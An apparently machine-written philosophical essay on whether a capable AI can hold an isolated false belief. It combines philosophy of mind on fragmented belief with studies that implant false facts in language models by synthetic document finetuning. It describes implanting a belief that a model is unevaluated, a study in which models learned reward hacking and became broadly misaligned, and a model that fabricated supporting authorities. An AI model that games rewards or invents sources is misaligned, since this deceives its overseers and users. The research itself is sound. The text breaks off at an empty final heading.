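# Can a capable AI hold an isolated false belief?

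## What would it mean for an AI to hold an isolated false belief?

An isolated false belief is a mistaken belief that influences some of an agent's answers or actions but does not enter its wider reasoning. People seem to hold such beliefs easily. An engineer can work with probabilities and still believe in a lucky lottery number. Whether a capable AI could do the same while the rest of its thinking stays accurate is a question for philosophers of mind and logicians as well as AI researchers, who now test it by training false claims into language models.

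Some falsehoods look much easier to isolate than others, and an invented piece of recent news is among the easiest. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a study of how deeply language models take in false claims, used a story that in January 2025 Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The model's training data ended before that date, so nothing in the data contradicted the story, and little else the model had learned depended on it.

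The same study taught models that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual advice is 350°F. This falsehood is connected to other facts, because recipes, baking times, smart oven settings, safety rules in commercial kitchens and even how fast a bakery's ovens wear out all depend on the baking temperature.

The belief that 222 + 222 = 555 is even harder to isolate, because subtracting 222 from both sides gives 222 = 333, and a capable reasoner uses arithmetic almost everywhere. The example comes from *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

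Yudkowsky uses the false sum in that passage as an analogy for corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. He thinks general intelligence makes corrigibility hard to maintain, much as the rest of arithmetic makes the false sum hard to maintain. The question about beliefs is therefore part of a larger question about whether training can keep an unnatural trait in place. It also matters in the nearer term, because some researchers want to implant false beliefs for testing, such as the belief that a model is not being evaluated. Others fear false beliefs that nobody has noticed, since users have little reason to check a model that is right about nearly everything.

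### Where a belief could sit in a language model

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Such a model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the prompt changes from one use to the next. The prompt is the text the model receives, which is a user's question, often preceded by standing instructions from a developer.

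Someone can introduce a false claim by writing it into the prompt, where it lasts as long as the conversation, or by changing the model's weights. The usual way to change the weights is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of texts or tasks. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the texts are machine-written documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that all treat the chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues typically used 40,000 of them for a single claim. More targeted methods overwrite one association in the weights, so that the model links "the optimal temperature for cake baking" to 450°F. Knowledge editing is the general name for all such attempts to change what a trained model takes to be true.

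To test whether the model has come to believe the claim, researchers first look at its answers. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text can show the model using the claim. Both the reasoning and the answers come from the model's internal activity, the numbers that the network computes to produce each word. A truth probe is a simple classifier that uses this activity to predict whether the model represents a statement as true.

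These kinds of evidence measure different things. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) tested an ordinary model with false facts in its prompt. When the model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as its source, so it was following an instruction more than drawing on knowledge. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared in its internal activity at well above their usual level while it processed answers that asserted the false fact.

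Philosophers dispute whether a language model has beliefs at all. Sutradhar and Roger use the word only to describe behavior, so a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as if it does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give some reason to think this usage is helpful. They took 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, playing the hidden-role game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments) and made 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. For highly capable models, they could infer one number per case from some of the responses, read it as a degree of belief, and use it to predict the others. These predictions ranked held-out responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, but were much less accurate for weaker models.

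An isolated belief would break that pattern, because an observer would need one number to explain the model's answers about recipes and a different one to explain its answers about ovens.

### Three kinds of isolation

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen offers a useful way to divide the subject. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, describes what is special about beliefs so mundane that nobody mentions them, such as that dogs have noses. People rely on them in every practical setting. They draw inferences from them, even while imagining or supposing something else. And they tend to lose them when the evidence turns. Remove any one of these properties and the result is a kind of isolation:

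- A belief is isolated from inference if it does not feed other conclusions.
- A belief is isolated by context if it is active in some situations and idle in others.
- A belief is isolated from evidence if contrary evidence does not reach it.

The cake example shows that each kind of isolation can occur without the other two. Suppose a model answers 450°F in every setting, and would go back to 350°F if a baker reported that the cakes kept burning. But when asked to estimate the bakery's maintenance bill, it assumes the ovens run at 350°F. That belief is isolated from inference only. The surgical edits that Slocum and colleagues tried had somewhat similar results, in that they often succeeded with one aspect or consequence of a claim but not with the rest.

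Suppose the model uses 450°F when it writes recipes, and works out what follows from it, but marks the same figure as a mistake when it checks a cookbook. The model still draws inferences from the belief and would still treat a burnt sponge as evidence against it, but the belief is not active in every situation. Slocum and colleagues saw this in a model fine-tuned to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law). The model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

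Van Leeuwen's human example comes from anthropological work on the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat their ancestors as real and powerful when building tombs or interpreting dreams, but represent death as total annihilation in other contexts. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) argue that a list of the information an agent possesses is not enough to explain its behaviour in cases like these. The explanation must also include access conditions, which are the situations, questions or tasks that make each piece of information available.

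Isolation from evidence is the easiest of the three to misdiagnose. Imagine a model that uses 450°F everywhere, including for maintenance bills, and keeps doing so however many cakes burn. One transcript in *Believe It or Not* comes close to this. The model mentions 350°F in its written reasoning, acknowledges that it is common advice, and settles on 450°F anyway. But that model did consider the contrary information before rejecting it. A reasoner who weighs the evidence and reaches the wrong conclusion is mistaken or stubborn, but its belief is still in contact with the evidence. A belief is isolated only if the evidence is somewhere in the system and never affects it.

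Isolation from inference keeps a false belief from distorting the agent's other beliefs, and isolation from evidence keeps those other beliefs from correcting it. An agent with only the second kind of isolation would risk spreading its error. Sutradhar and Roger saw a little of this in models that they had trained to treat facts in the prompt as their own knowledge. Given a false fact, a model invented supporting authorities and dismissed the true account as outdated. With enough of these additions, an agent that started with one wrong belief about cakes would have a wrong theory of baking. So the demanding version of an isolated false belief, one lasting falsehood in an otherwise accurate mind, seems to need both kinds of isolation, or a context so narrow that it provides much of each.

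These properties come in degrees, and Van Leeuwen says that some of them vary independently. Slocum and colleagues measure something close to the opposite of isolation, which they call belief depth: whether the model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents truths. Van Leeuwen holds that an ordinary belief gives way to evidence, whereas Slocum and colleagues expect a real one to hold up under pressure. These views are compatible if the pressure is mostly insistence without evidence. Someone who knows that cakes bake at 350°F should not drop the belief because a stranger insists on 450°F, but should reconsider if cakes baked at 350°F keep coming out raw.

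### Ignorance, lying, role-play and idle falsehoods

A false belief differs from ignorance in that it gives the AI an answer, though a wrong one. In Slocum and colleagues' study, the unmodified model declined to answer about half the time when asked about events after its training data ended. After fine-tuning on false versions of those events, it declined a fifth of the time.

Someone who fails to combine information they already have can look ignorant. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of a chess player who knows the board and the rules but doesn't see that his move allows an easy checkmate. Schwarz describes this as a problem of access. A model is in the same position if it can explain how heat wears out ovens, also gives the answer 450°F, and never connects the two.

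To lie, a speaker must contradict something they believe. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) applies this idea to test honesty in AI systems. It first pressures a model to say something false, then asks about the same proposition three times without pressure. If the unpressured answers agree with each other and the pressured one contradicts them, the model counts as lying. If the unpressured answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the model counts as having no belief. The benchmark scores accuracy separately, so a model that sincerely repeats a falsehood is rated honest but inaccurate.

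The method works well for beliefs that hold across situations, but not for beliefs isolated by context. If the pressured prompt activated the false belief, the method would record a sincere answer as a lie. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points to the underlying problem. It is easy to catch a language model asserting one thing and then its opposite, but if the model only talks and never acts, it is not obvious what evidence should determine which assertion it believes.

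A model can role-play convincingly without adopting the character's beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned a model to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, and it identified itself as the character 98% of the time. They then tested claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. On a truth probe scaled so that 0 is the model's typical reading for a falsehood and 1 for a truth, these claims moved up by only 0.05. The model defended such a claim 14% of the time when challenged, and reasoned from it in about a third of follow-up questions.

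After a more intensive kind of character training, the same model defended the claims 62% of the time and the probe reading rose by 0.12, though the paper concedes that such probes may partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text. Role-play and belief look like the two ends of a range here, so it is unwise to classify a model as doing one or the other based on its answers to direct questions. Slocum and colleagues found the same problem with direct questions when they told a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model scored well on those questions, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning.

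A model can also learn that a character believes something without believing it itself. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a short research note, describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on documents saying that "Qwen3" believes something false. The fine-tuned model acted on the falsehood to a moderate extent when doing so was harmless, and much less when it would hurt the user. When the same information was given in the prompt instead, the model did not adopt the falsehood at all.

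Finally, some false beliefs affect nothing else because nothing depends on them. If a model has the wrong colour for the shutters of a village bakery that closed in 1931, the mistake may last indefinitely without any barrier separating it from the model's other beliefs. A belief is isolated in the interesting sense when it doesn't affect everything it should, and we can observe this only where the agent has some occasion to make the connection. At first, almost nothing depends on the Indonesian story, but that changes once somebody asks the model for a list of BRICS members.

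### "Capable" and "stable"

A lookup table with one corrupted entry could return 555 for 222 + 222 indefinitely, and that wouldn't be puzzling. An isolated false belief is puzzling only in a capable agent, meaning one that succeeds across many new tasks, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Each new task could bring the false belief into conflict with one of the agent's true beliefs.

A belief is stable if it survives reflection, evidence and further training. Slocum and colleagues test reflection directly, by telling a model that its fine-tuning included something false and asking it to answer from common sense and first principles. Evidence can be a user's argument, a document, or the result of an action that went wrong. Further training threatens the belief in a different way, by changing the model's weights. In the words of MIRI's list, reality "hits back" at wrong beliefs, because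 they produce wrong predictions and training corrects whatever produced them.

A belief can also persist through further training without changing that training's effects. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task, as acceptable. The method was SDF, although the implanted claim was about what is acceptable rather than a plain fact. The models then described reward hacking favourably. Jose and Stastny next trained them by trial and error on tasks with exploitable flaws, and the models learned to cheat. Earlier work had found that learning to cheat can make a model misbehave far beyond the tasks in question, and that presenting the cheating as acceptable during that training prevents the spread. The implanted belief did not prevent it, and the models became broadly misaligned even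 though they spoke of reward hacking with approval.

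## If nothing else in the mind uses it, is it a belief?

A system could answer "555" whenever someone types "What is 222 + 222?" but otherwise add correctly. It would give 444 for 111 + 333, and it would bill a customer £444 for two ovens at £222 each. The false answer is about as isolated as it could be, but it seems to be a reflex rather than a belief. If the system billed £555 for the ovens, the falsehood would look much more like a belief, but it would no longer be isolated. More generally, if a state must be used in reasoning to count as a belief, as seems to be the case, then a false belief can't be isolated.

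A reflex also can't be mistaken. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate the problem with a frog whose neural state responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. To call its response to a bee a mistake, we have to say what the state is supposed to respond to, and philosophers often look for the answer in the evolution or learning that produced it. If someone trained our system to print "555" after that one question, the state does what training selected it to do. The printed sentence is false, but the system has made an error only if the state is part of a mechanism for getting sums right.

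### What a belief has to do

For a functionalist, a state counts as a belief because of its causal role: what produces it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), quote a similar definition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires if that belief and your others were true. Someone who wanted to charge the right amount and believed the false sum would bill £555. Our system bills £444, so by this definition it believes the correct sum and has an odd habit of stating the false one.

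Some philosophers would judge what the system believes by its answer rather than by the bill. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* discusses people whose words and actions conflict. Intellectualists, whom its author Marley-Payne opposes, hold that such people believe what they say. An intellectualist could therefore attribute the false belief to our system based on a single sentence.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, asked what separates beliefs from the other information that a mind stores and relies on. In one of his examples, an experimenter showed men two photographs of the same girl, with her pupils enlarged in one. The men found that photograph more attractive but couldn't say why. Something in them had registered the size of the pupils, but Stich resists the idea that they believed the pupils were larger. He calls such states subdoxastic, roughly "below belief".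 The grammatical rules that fluent speakers follow but can't state are probably another case.

Stich thinks beliefs have two features that these states lack. People can normally become aware of their beliefs and report them, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can combine with others to support almost any conclusion. Suppose you learn that if a certain grammatical rule holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you believe the rule, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken, but you won't if the rule is merely stored in your language system.

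We could give our system the same test by telling it that if 222 + 222 = 555, the warehouse is full. As described, it would not draw that conclusion. It can report the false sum but can't do anything else with it, so the stored sum has only one of Stich's two features. His discussion of the photographs suggests that he would not call this a belief. Some of the men could have noticed the pupils if asked, but Stich still leans against calling their original state a belief, because it was isolated from inference. He suggests that the question would have prompted them to form a new belief. Similarly, once a language model has written "555", the number is part of the text it is working from, and the model could start to reason from it.

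Gilbert Harman argued that anything the mind uses in inference the way it uses beliefs is itself a belief, even the stimulation of the retina. By that standard, the state behind "555" might be a belief too. Stich replies that inference can involve states that aren't beliefs. If we called them all beliefs, we would need a new word for the ones that combine freely.

### Interpreting the system from outside

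Donald Davidson studied belief by asking how someone could interpret a stranger's speech from scratch. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) explains that, in his view, the interpreter has to start by assuming that the stranger is mostly a "believer of truths", and can attribute beliefs only if they form a largely coherent system. This is a kind of holism, on which nothing counts as a belief by itself.

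The correct sums around our system's error support the case for belief, since they are the reason for reading its "222" as a number. They also make sense of a mistake about one sum, but only if the mistake has some connection to them. If the system never relates its answer to doubling, subtracting or counting, an interpreter could equally treat the question as a request for a password and "555" as the password. So a follower of Davidson could find a false belief about 222 + 222 only in a system whose answer is less isolated than ours.

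Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that whether something has beliefs depends on whether you can predict its behaviour reliably and extensively by treating it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. When it fails, you can fall back on the design stance and ask how the thing was built to work, as you would with an alarm clock.

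Dennett tells of a man in a bar who phoned a biologist to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when the biologist said no. Dennett thinks it would take "a bit of a story" to persuade us that the man really believed rabbits were birds, because false beliefs normally grow out of true ones. For example, someone may wrongly believe there is a snake on the barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one.

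Nothing comparable explains our system's answer. The intentional stance wrongly predicts that it will say 444, though the same kind of prediction works for every other sum. Attributing the false belief to the system would correct this prediction but make others wrong, such as the one about the bill, so it is better to take the design stance and call the answer a fault. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* supports the same verdict. It proposes that we talk of beliefs only where doing so unifies episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated, and a single wrong answer gives us nothing to unify. In synthetic document finetuning, by contrast, the documents the model was trained on give a falsehood something like the history Dennett asks for.

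### Belief as a matter of degree

Suppose we alter the system one step at a time. It starts to answer "555" when someone asks for double 222. Then it bills £555 for two £222 ovens, and £777 when the customer adds a third. Finally it subtracts 222 from both sides of 222 + 222 = 555 and concludes that 222 = 333. Each change connects the false sum to a little more of the system's reasoning, and none is obviously the point where a belief begins.

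This is the main argument for treating belief as graded. Stich similarly says that a state represents a fact to the extent that its causes, inferences or other effects resemble those of a belief in that fact, with no minimum resemblance required. The dilemma seems unavoidable only if a belief must enter all of an agent's reasoning or none of it. A system that uses the false sum in billing but not in algebra can coherently be said to have a partly isolated false belief. If the state were totally isolated, nothing would make it a belief.

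One worry about a graded notion of belief is that it counts too many things as having beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, may meet some conditions on representation to some degree, but reply that language models meet them to a much higher degree. A more serious worry comes from Stich's own view of the mind, in which beliefs form one integrated system and subdoxastic states belong to separate, special-purpose systems. If he is right, most states may be either well integrated or barely integrated, in which case half-integrated falsehoods would be possible but rare.

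There is one fairly good argument for counting a totally isolated state as a belief. Stich allows that an unconscious state might still be a belief if some mechanism is blocking the person's normal awareness of it. By the same reasoning, a falsehood could be cut off from inference and still be a belief if it would combine freely with other beliefs once the block was gone. But the block must be able to lift in some circumstances, because otherwise nothing distinguishes the blocked belief from a reflex.

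Isolation from evidence raises a similar problem. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, which has two premises: you believe something only if you ought to revise it when faced with strong counter-evidence, and you ought to do only what you can. It follows that a state no evidence could change isn't a belief. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that language models adjust to new information within a conversation, so the argument doesn't rule out beliefs in them just because their weights stay fixed during use. Helton's argument gives more reason to doubt that a model believes a falsehood if the falsehood survives every correction and the model otherwise takes correction well.

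A researcher might implant a false belief in a model so that it behaves as if nobody were testing it. For this to work, the model has to do more than say "no" when asked whether it is being evaluated. The false belief has to influence how the model plans and acts, so the belief can't be completely isolated.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein wanted criteria for belief that researchers could apply inside a language model. They consider its behaviour a poor guide, partly because a model can't collect on a bet, but researchers can inspect every number in the network. So they look for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and uses the marks to work out what to write. Their four conditions, all matters of degree, apply to the model's whole way of marking truth, whereas an isolated falsehood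 would be one wrong mark within it.

Accuracy requires the marks to be mostly right on settled questions, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. One wrong mark among thousands makes little difference. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since whoever controls a model's training data can deceive it as thoroughly as Descartes' demon. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test. Researchers who use synthetic document finetuning are in the demon's position, and a model they have taught to believe that cakes bake at 450°F might be quite reasonable, though wrong.

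Coherence is a harder requirement for an isolated falsehood to meet. The model's true and false marks should be roughly consistent with each other, stay the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extend to logical combinations of sentences. A model that marks "222 + 222 = 555" as true should also mark "555 is twice 222" as true and "222 + 222 = 444" as false. Each additional mark like these makes the state more like a belief but also spreads the error a little further. The error could extend to a few paraphrases and stay mostly isolated, but it would no longer be isolated if the marks were fully coherent.

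An isolated falsehood could fully satisfy uniformity, which requires that one method of reading the marks work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. If the model marks the false sum as true the same way it marks "Paris is in France", it stores the falsehood like any other belief, even if it rarely uses it. If it marks the sum as false but still prints "555", the answer looks more like role-play or a reflex. Real models may not be very uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence that models represent truth differently even in positive and negative statements about cities. They add that a model that tracked truth in different ways for different kinds of statements would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

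The last condition, use, requires the model to rely on the marks when it produces text. Researchers can test this by altering the internal activity so that the model represents a truth as a falsehood, and checking whether its answers get worse. For the false sum, they would make the opposite change and expect the answers to improve. If only the answer to "What is 222 + 222?" improved, the model would have been using the state narrowly. If invoices and estimates improved as well, the model would have been reasoning with the state. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that there is no comprehensive test of use, because nobody understands a model's overall algorithm well enough.

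The four conditions don't require a belief to last, so a falsehood could count as a belief and still disappear in the next round of training.

### Do language models have beliefs at all?

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets their conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein are confident that models represent the world, but undecided about whether they act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When they edited that activity, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using the information.

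Goldstein and Levinstein answer three sceptical challenges:

- Some critics argue that a model trained on text has no contact with the things the text is about. They reply that cats cause text about cats, that a capable model could form hypotheses about whatever produced its text, and that many models now process images too.
- The "stochastic parrots" argument is that models are trained only to predict the next word. They reply that representing the world may be a good way to predict it.
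- Others suspect that models merely memorise answers. They point to a network trained on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around as on a clock face. It first memorised its examples, then learned a general method, and then discarded what it had memorised.

The addition network doesn't show that a memorised "555" would disappear once a model had learned to add, because the answers it discarded agreed with its general method and "555" would not. Othello-GPT may choose its moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles, and one wrong rule could easily survive among them. But Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that such a system is less psychological, so a falsehood may be easiest to isolate in the kind of system where it is least like a belief.

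They regard instability as the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because a small change in a prompt's wording can greatly alter a model's behaviour. In reply, they suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might not always say what it believes. Suppose a model says 555 in one conversation and 444 in another. If the conversations involve different agents, neither agent has to have an isolated belief. If a single agent is telling users what they want to hear, at least one of the answers is a lie. The falsehood is an isolated belief only if one agent sincerely gives both answers, which is how philosophers who think of minds as fragmented would describe the case.

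Other philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from the text itself. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models lack. On that view, "555" is meaningless, so it can't be false. This wouldn't settle whether models have beliefs, since a person can have beliefs and still recite French phonetically without meaning anything by it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) is more permissive, arguing that our everyday practice of attributing beliefs gives us some reason to attribute them to language models too, though further evidence could override that reason.

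The philosopher David Chalmers offers a way to set the dispute aside. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. Interpretationists such as Dennett understand belief itself this way, but Chalmers takes no position on whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds the term useful because it lets us say, for example, that the chatbot Claude seems to quasi-believe in the importance of animal welfare, without crediting it with a human kind of belief.

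Quasi-belief is usually enough for studying isolated falsehoods. Researchers can ask whether a model quasi-believes that cakes bake at 450°F, and how widely it acts on that, without first settling whether it has a mind. But the term doesn't remove the dilemma, because a system that says "555" once and always bills correctly afterward is no easier to interpret as quasi-believing the false sum than as believing it.

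## How can one mind hold beliefs that never meet?

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis described three beliefs he used to hold about Princeton, New Jersey. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, which contradicts the third. Yet he held all three at once and used different ones on different occasions.

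Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs were divided into fragments, bodies of information that guide a person in some situations but not others. One fragment included his belief about the street's direction, another included his belief about the railway's, and both included the belief that the street and railway were parallel. His beliefs never all came into action at once.

Each fragment was consistent, and he could reason freely within it. If Nassau Street ran east–west and the railway was parallel to it, then the railway ran east–west too. But he couldn't combine what he thought about the street's direction with what he thought about the railway's, because no fragment contained both. So Lewis denied that he had ever believed the three claims as a single statement, although he believed each of them. (Logicians have used the same idea to avoid saying that people believe everything their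 beliefs imply.)

A fragment can confine a mistake to one part of the mind, but the mistake may still lead to others there. If Lewis drew every conclusion that followed from his street fragment, he was wrong about the railway as well as the street. The mistake also depended on the fragments staying separate. Once he put them together, he immediately decided that the street and the railway both run roughly northeast–southwest.

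Lewis's fragments contradicted each other, but he thought a mind divided this way could also contain an error that contradicts nothing else the person believes. An isolated false belief could either contradict other beliefs in the same mind or be consistent with all of them.

### An atlas instead of a map

The case is awkward for Stalnaker's definition of belief, which ties what people believe to what they are disposed to do, because it is hard to say how someone would walk around a town if they believed a street was both parallel to a railway and nowhere near parallel to it. Stalnaker's solution, which Elga and Rayo quote, was that one person can have several belief states at once. The person believes something if at least one of these states entails it, and different states can produce different behaviour.

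In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan imagines how Lewis's beliefs about Princeton would show in his behavior. If you ask Lewis which way is north while he is walking along Nassau Street, he points across the street. If you ask him on the train, he points along the track. In both places he says that the street and the track are parallel. These answers can't all be true, but Egan argues that Lewis acts like someone with two ordinary maps rather than one contradictory set of beliefs. He doesn't choose directions at random or read up on exotic geometry.

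Frank Ramsey called belief a map by which we steer. Seth Yalcin replaced the map with an atlas, from which we select a page to suit the occasion. In Yalcin's theory, people believe things relative to questions, so changing the question can change which beliefs guide them.

To predict what someone will do, we need to know both what they believe and when they use each belief. Another person could have Lewis's two maps but use the railway map on the street and the street map on the train. Knowing where the person is isn't enough either, because they can use different beliefs for different tasks at the same moment. Stalnaker described a chess player who plays shrewdly but can't explain his strategy. In Egan's version, the man plays expert chess in a common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. He uses good information to play and bad information to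 talk. A language model that solves a problem and comments on it in the same reply could be divided in this way too.

Evidence can also change one map but not another. Egan describes a friend who, when a power cut turned off his television, went upstairs to check his email on a computer that needed the same electricity. He knew how computers work, but he had updated only his beliefs about the television, not the ones he used to plan the rest of his evening. Egan points out that if new evidence changed every map equally, the maps would grow more alike until the division disappeared, so they stay separate only if some of them miss some of the evidence. A belief that is used only in certain contexts therefore tends to be isolated from evidence too, because it may never be corrected if it is idle when the evidence arrives.

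A divided mind isn't obviously worse than a unified one. Egan has argued that if you can't help forming some beliefs unreliably, it is better to keep them separate, so that they can't distort the rest of your thinking or misdirect much of your behaviour. He also considers a philosophy student who becomes convinced that there is no such thing as causation but still has to play billiards after the seminar. It may be reasonable for the student to rely on that conviction when arguing philosophy and on an ordinary belief in causation when playing billiards.

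Bendana (2024) concludes in *Fragmentation and Some Applications* that if the rules of rationality apply only within fragments, then even an idealised agent can't be irrational for having fragments that contradict each other. But he finds some rules that apply across fragments compelling, so he doesn't treat this as a settled defence of divided minds.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo make the idea of an atlas more exact, starting with the example of phone books. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which listed the same people and numbers as the ordinary ones but in order of number. A hacker with a reverse book could quickly find out whose number he had, instead of searching hundreds of pages of an ordinary book. The way information is stored can make it available for one purpose and practically unavailable for another.

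People can also recall a fact when asked one question but not when asked another. Elga and Rayo describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. Jack immediately says that she's the person in 23-H when asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, but when asked who lives in 23-H, he struggles and can't come up with the name.

If we say that Jack believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we predict that he can answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we predict that he can answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with an access table. Each row pairs an access condition, such as being given a name and asked for an apartment, with the information available to him in that condition. To predict what he will do, we find the row that fits his situation and assume he will use the information there to try to satisfy his desires.

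Access tables are most useful when their rows conflict. Suppose one witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. A second witness picks beardless men but describes a bearded one to the artist. We could describe both witnesses as confused about the beard, but an access table also shows how they differ, which the police would want to know.

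We can build one for Slocum and colleagues' gravity model, which used a false law to solve problems but could reject it when criticising a text. If it did so consistently, and fell back on the true law as a critic, a simplified table would look like this:

| Access condition | Information available | If the distance doubles, gravity falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a physics problem | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | one eighth |
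| Criticising a text about physics | Gravity follows an inverse square law | one quarter |

As with Lewis, the two rows overlap, since gravity weakens with distance in both. If the model is trying to be accurate, we can predict that it will answer "one eighth" in an exercise and then mark the same answer wrong in a student's homework. A model with the rows swapped would do the exercise correctly but mark the student's correct answer wrong, so its users would have to check its grading instead of its exercises.

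Lewis and Stalnaker's rule requires only one row for belief, so by that rule this model believes both laws. Elga and Rayo reject the rule. They would say the model believes the inverse cube law only if the whole table predicts enough of the behaviour people ordinarily associate with believing it. The answer may depend on how much of the model's work falls under each row.

The table doesn't specify what makes the model switch between laws. Elga and Rayo leave this out deliberately so that they can compare creatures with completely different kinds of minds, such as a bar full of aliens who all have the same piece of information. That makes access tables convenient for language models, because we can fill in the rows without assuming that a model's memory works like ours. But it also means that we can't use the table to predict what will happen if we ask the model to solve a problem and then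 criticise its own solution, so we would have to try it and add a row.

A difference between rows can also come from the questions rather than from a division in the mind. Aronowitz (2023), in *The Fragmented Mind*, criticises a case of Egan's in which someone can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* but says yes when asked if it was Gretl. The second question includes the name, so most people would find it easier, whether or not their minds are divided. Similarly, if a prompt mentions the inverse square law, a correct answer from the gravity model may come partly from the prompt.

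### Patterns in behaviour or separate stores?

Aronowitz, reviewing a collection of papers on the subject, points out that "fragment" means different things in two theories. For Elga and Rayo, Yalcin and the philosopher Daniel Greco, having fragments just means being disposed to behave in ways best explained by more than one set of beliefs. For others, fragments are real parts of the mind, and psychologists could discover how many a person has.

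In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) argue that the mind really is divided into many separate stores of information. They contrast this with the popular picture of a "web of belief", a single connected network in which any change leads to adjustments elsewhere. Each store has a heading, usually the place where you acquired the information, though an important subject can have its own store. If you learn the word "pusillanimous" in a café called Bar Bert, you put it in your Bar Bert store, and you will remember it faster if someone first reminds you of the café. You may also have copies of one belief in several stores, and correcting one copy doesn't change the others.

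Contradictory beliefs in different stores normally cause no trouble, because only one of the stores is active. But if something activates both, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the mind to merge the two stores into a consistent one by deleting the weaker belief, deactivating it, or moving it to another store where it has few connections to the rest of the person's thinking. They admit that this is speculative. Their evidence is that people who have changed their minds struggle to recall their previous opinion and tend to think they always held the new one.

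If fragments are only patterns in behaviour, two fragments merge when we no longer need two sets of beliefs to explain what the person does. The merging isn't a separate event with its own cause. Aronowitz notes that on this view we can ask when someone's behaviour starts to diverge, but not what mental process created the fragment. The behavioural theory is therefore compatible with almost any answer about when fragments merge.

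The difference matters for the gravity model. If it has separate stores like the ones Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe, then having it solve a problem and criticise the solution in one conversation should bring the two laws together, and the model should keep only one. Even then, the conflict could return in the next conversation, because the model's weights would be unchanged. An access table would record either outcome, but we couldn't use it to predict which would occur.

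Lewis's experience only partly fits the merging theory. His beliefs changed as soon as he considered them together. But if he had simply dropped the weaker belief about direction, he would have concluded that both routes ran east–west or both ran north–south. Instead he adopted a direction he hadn't previously assigned to either route, so he must have done more than delete a belief.

Aronowitz offers a harder case. Augustine describes in his *Confessions* how he came to believe that God is immaterial but could not stop thinking of God as something spread out in space. He noticed the conflict and tried to drive the images away, but they came back almost at once. He may have kept picturing God this way without still believing it. If he did still believe it, he repeatedly considered the two beliefs together without resolving the conflict.

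### Does talk of fragments explain anything?

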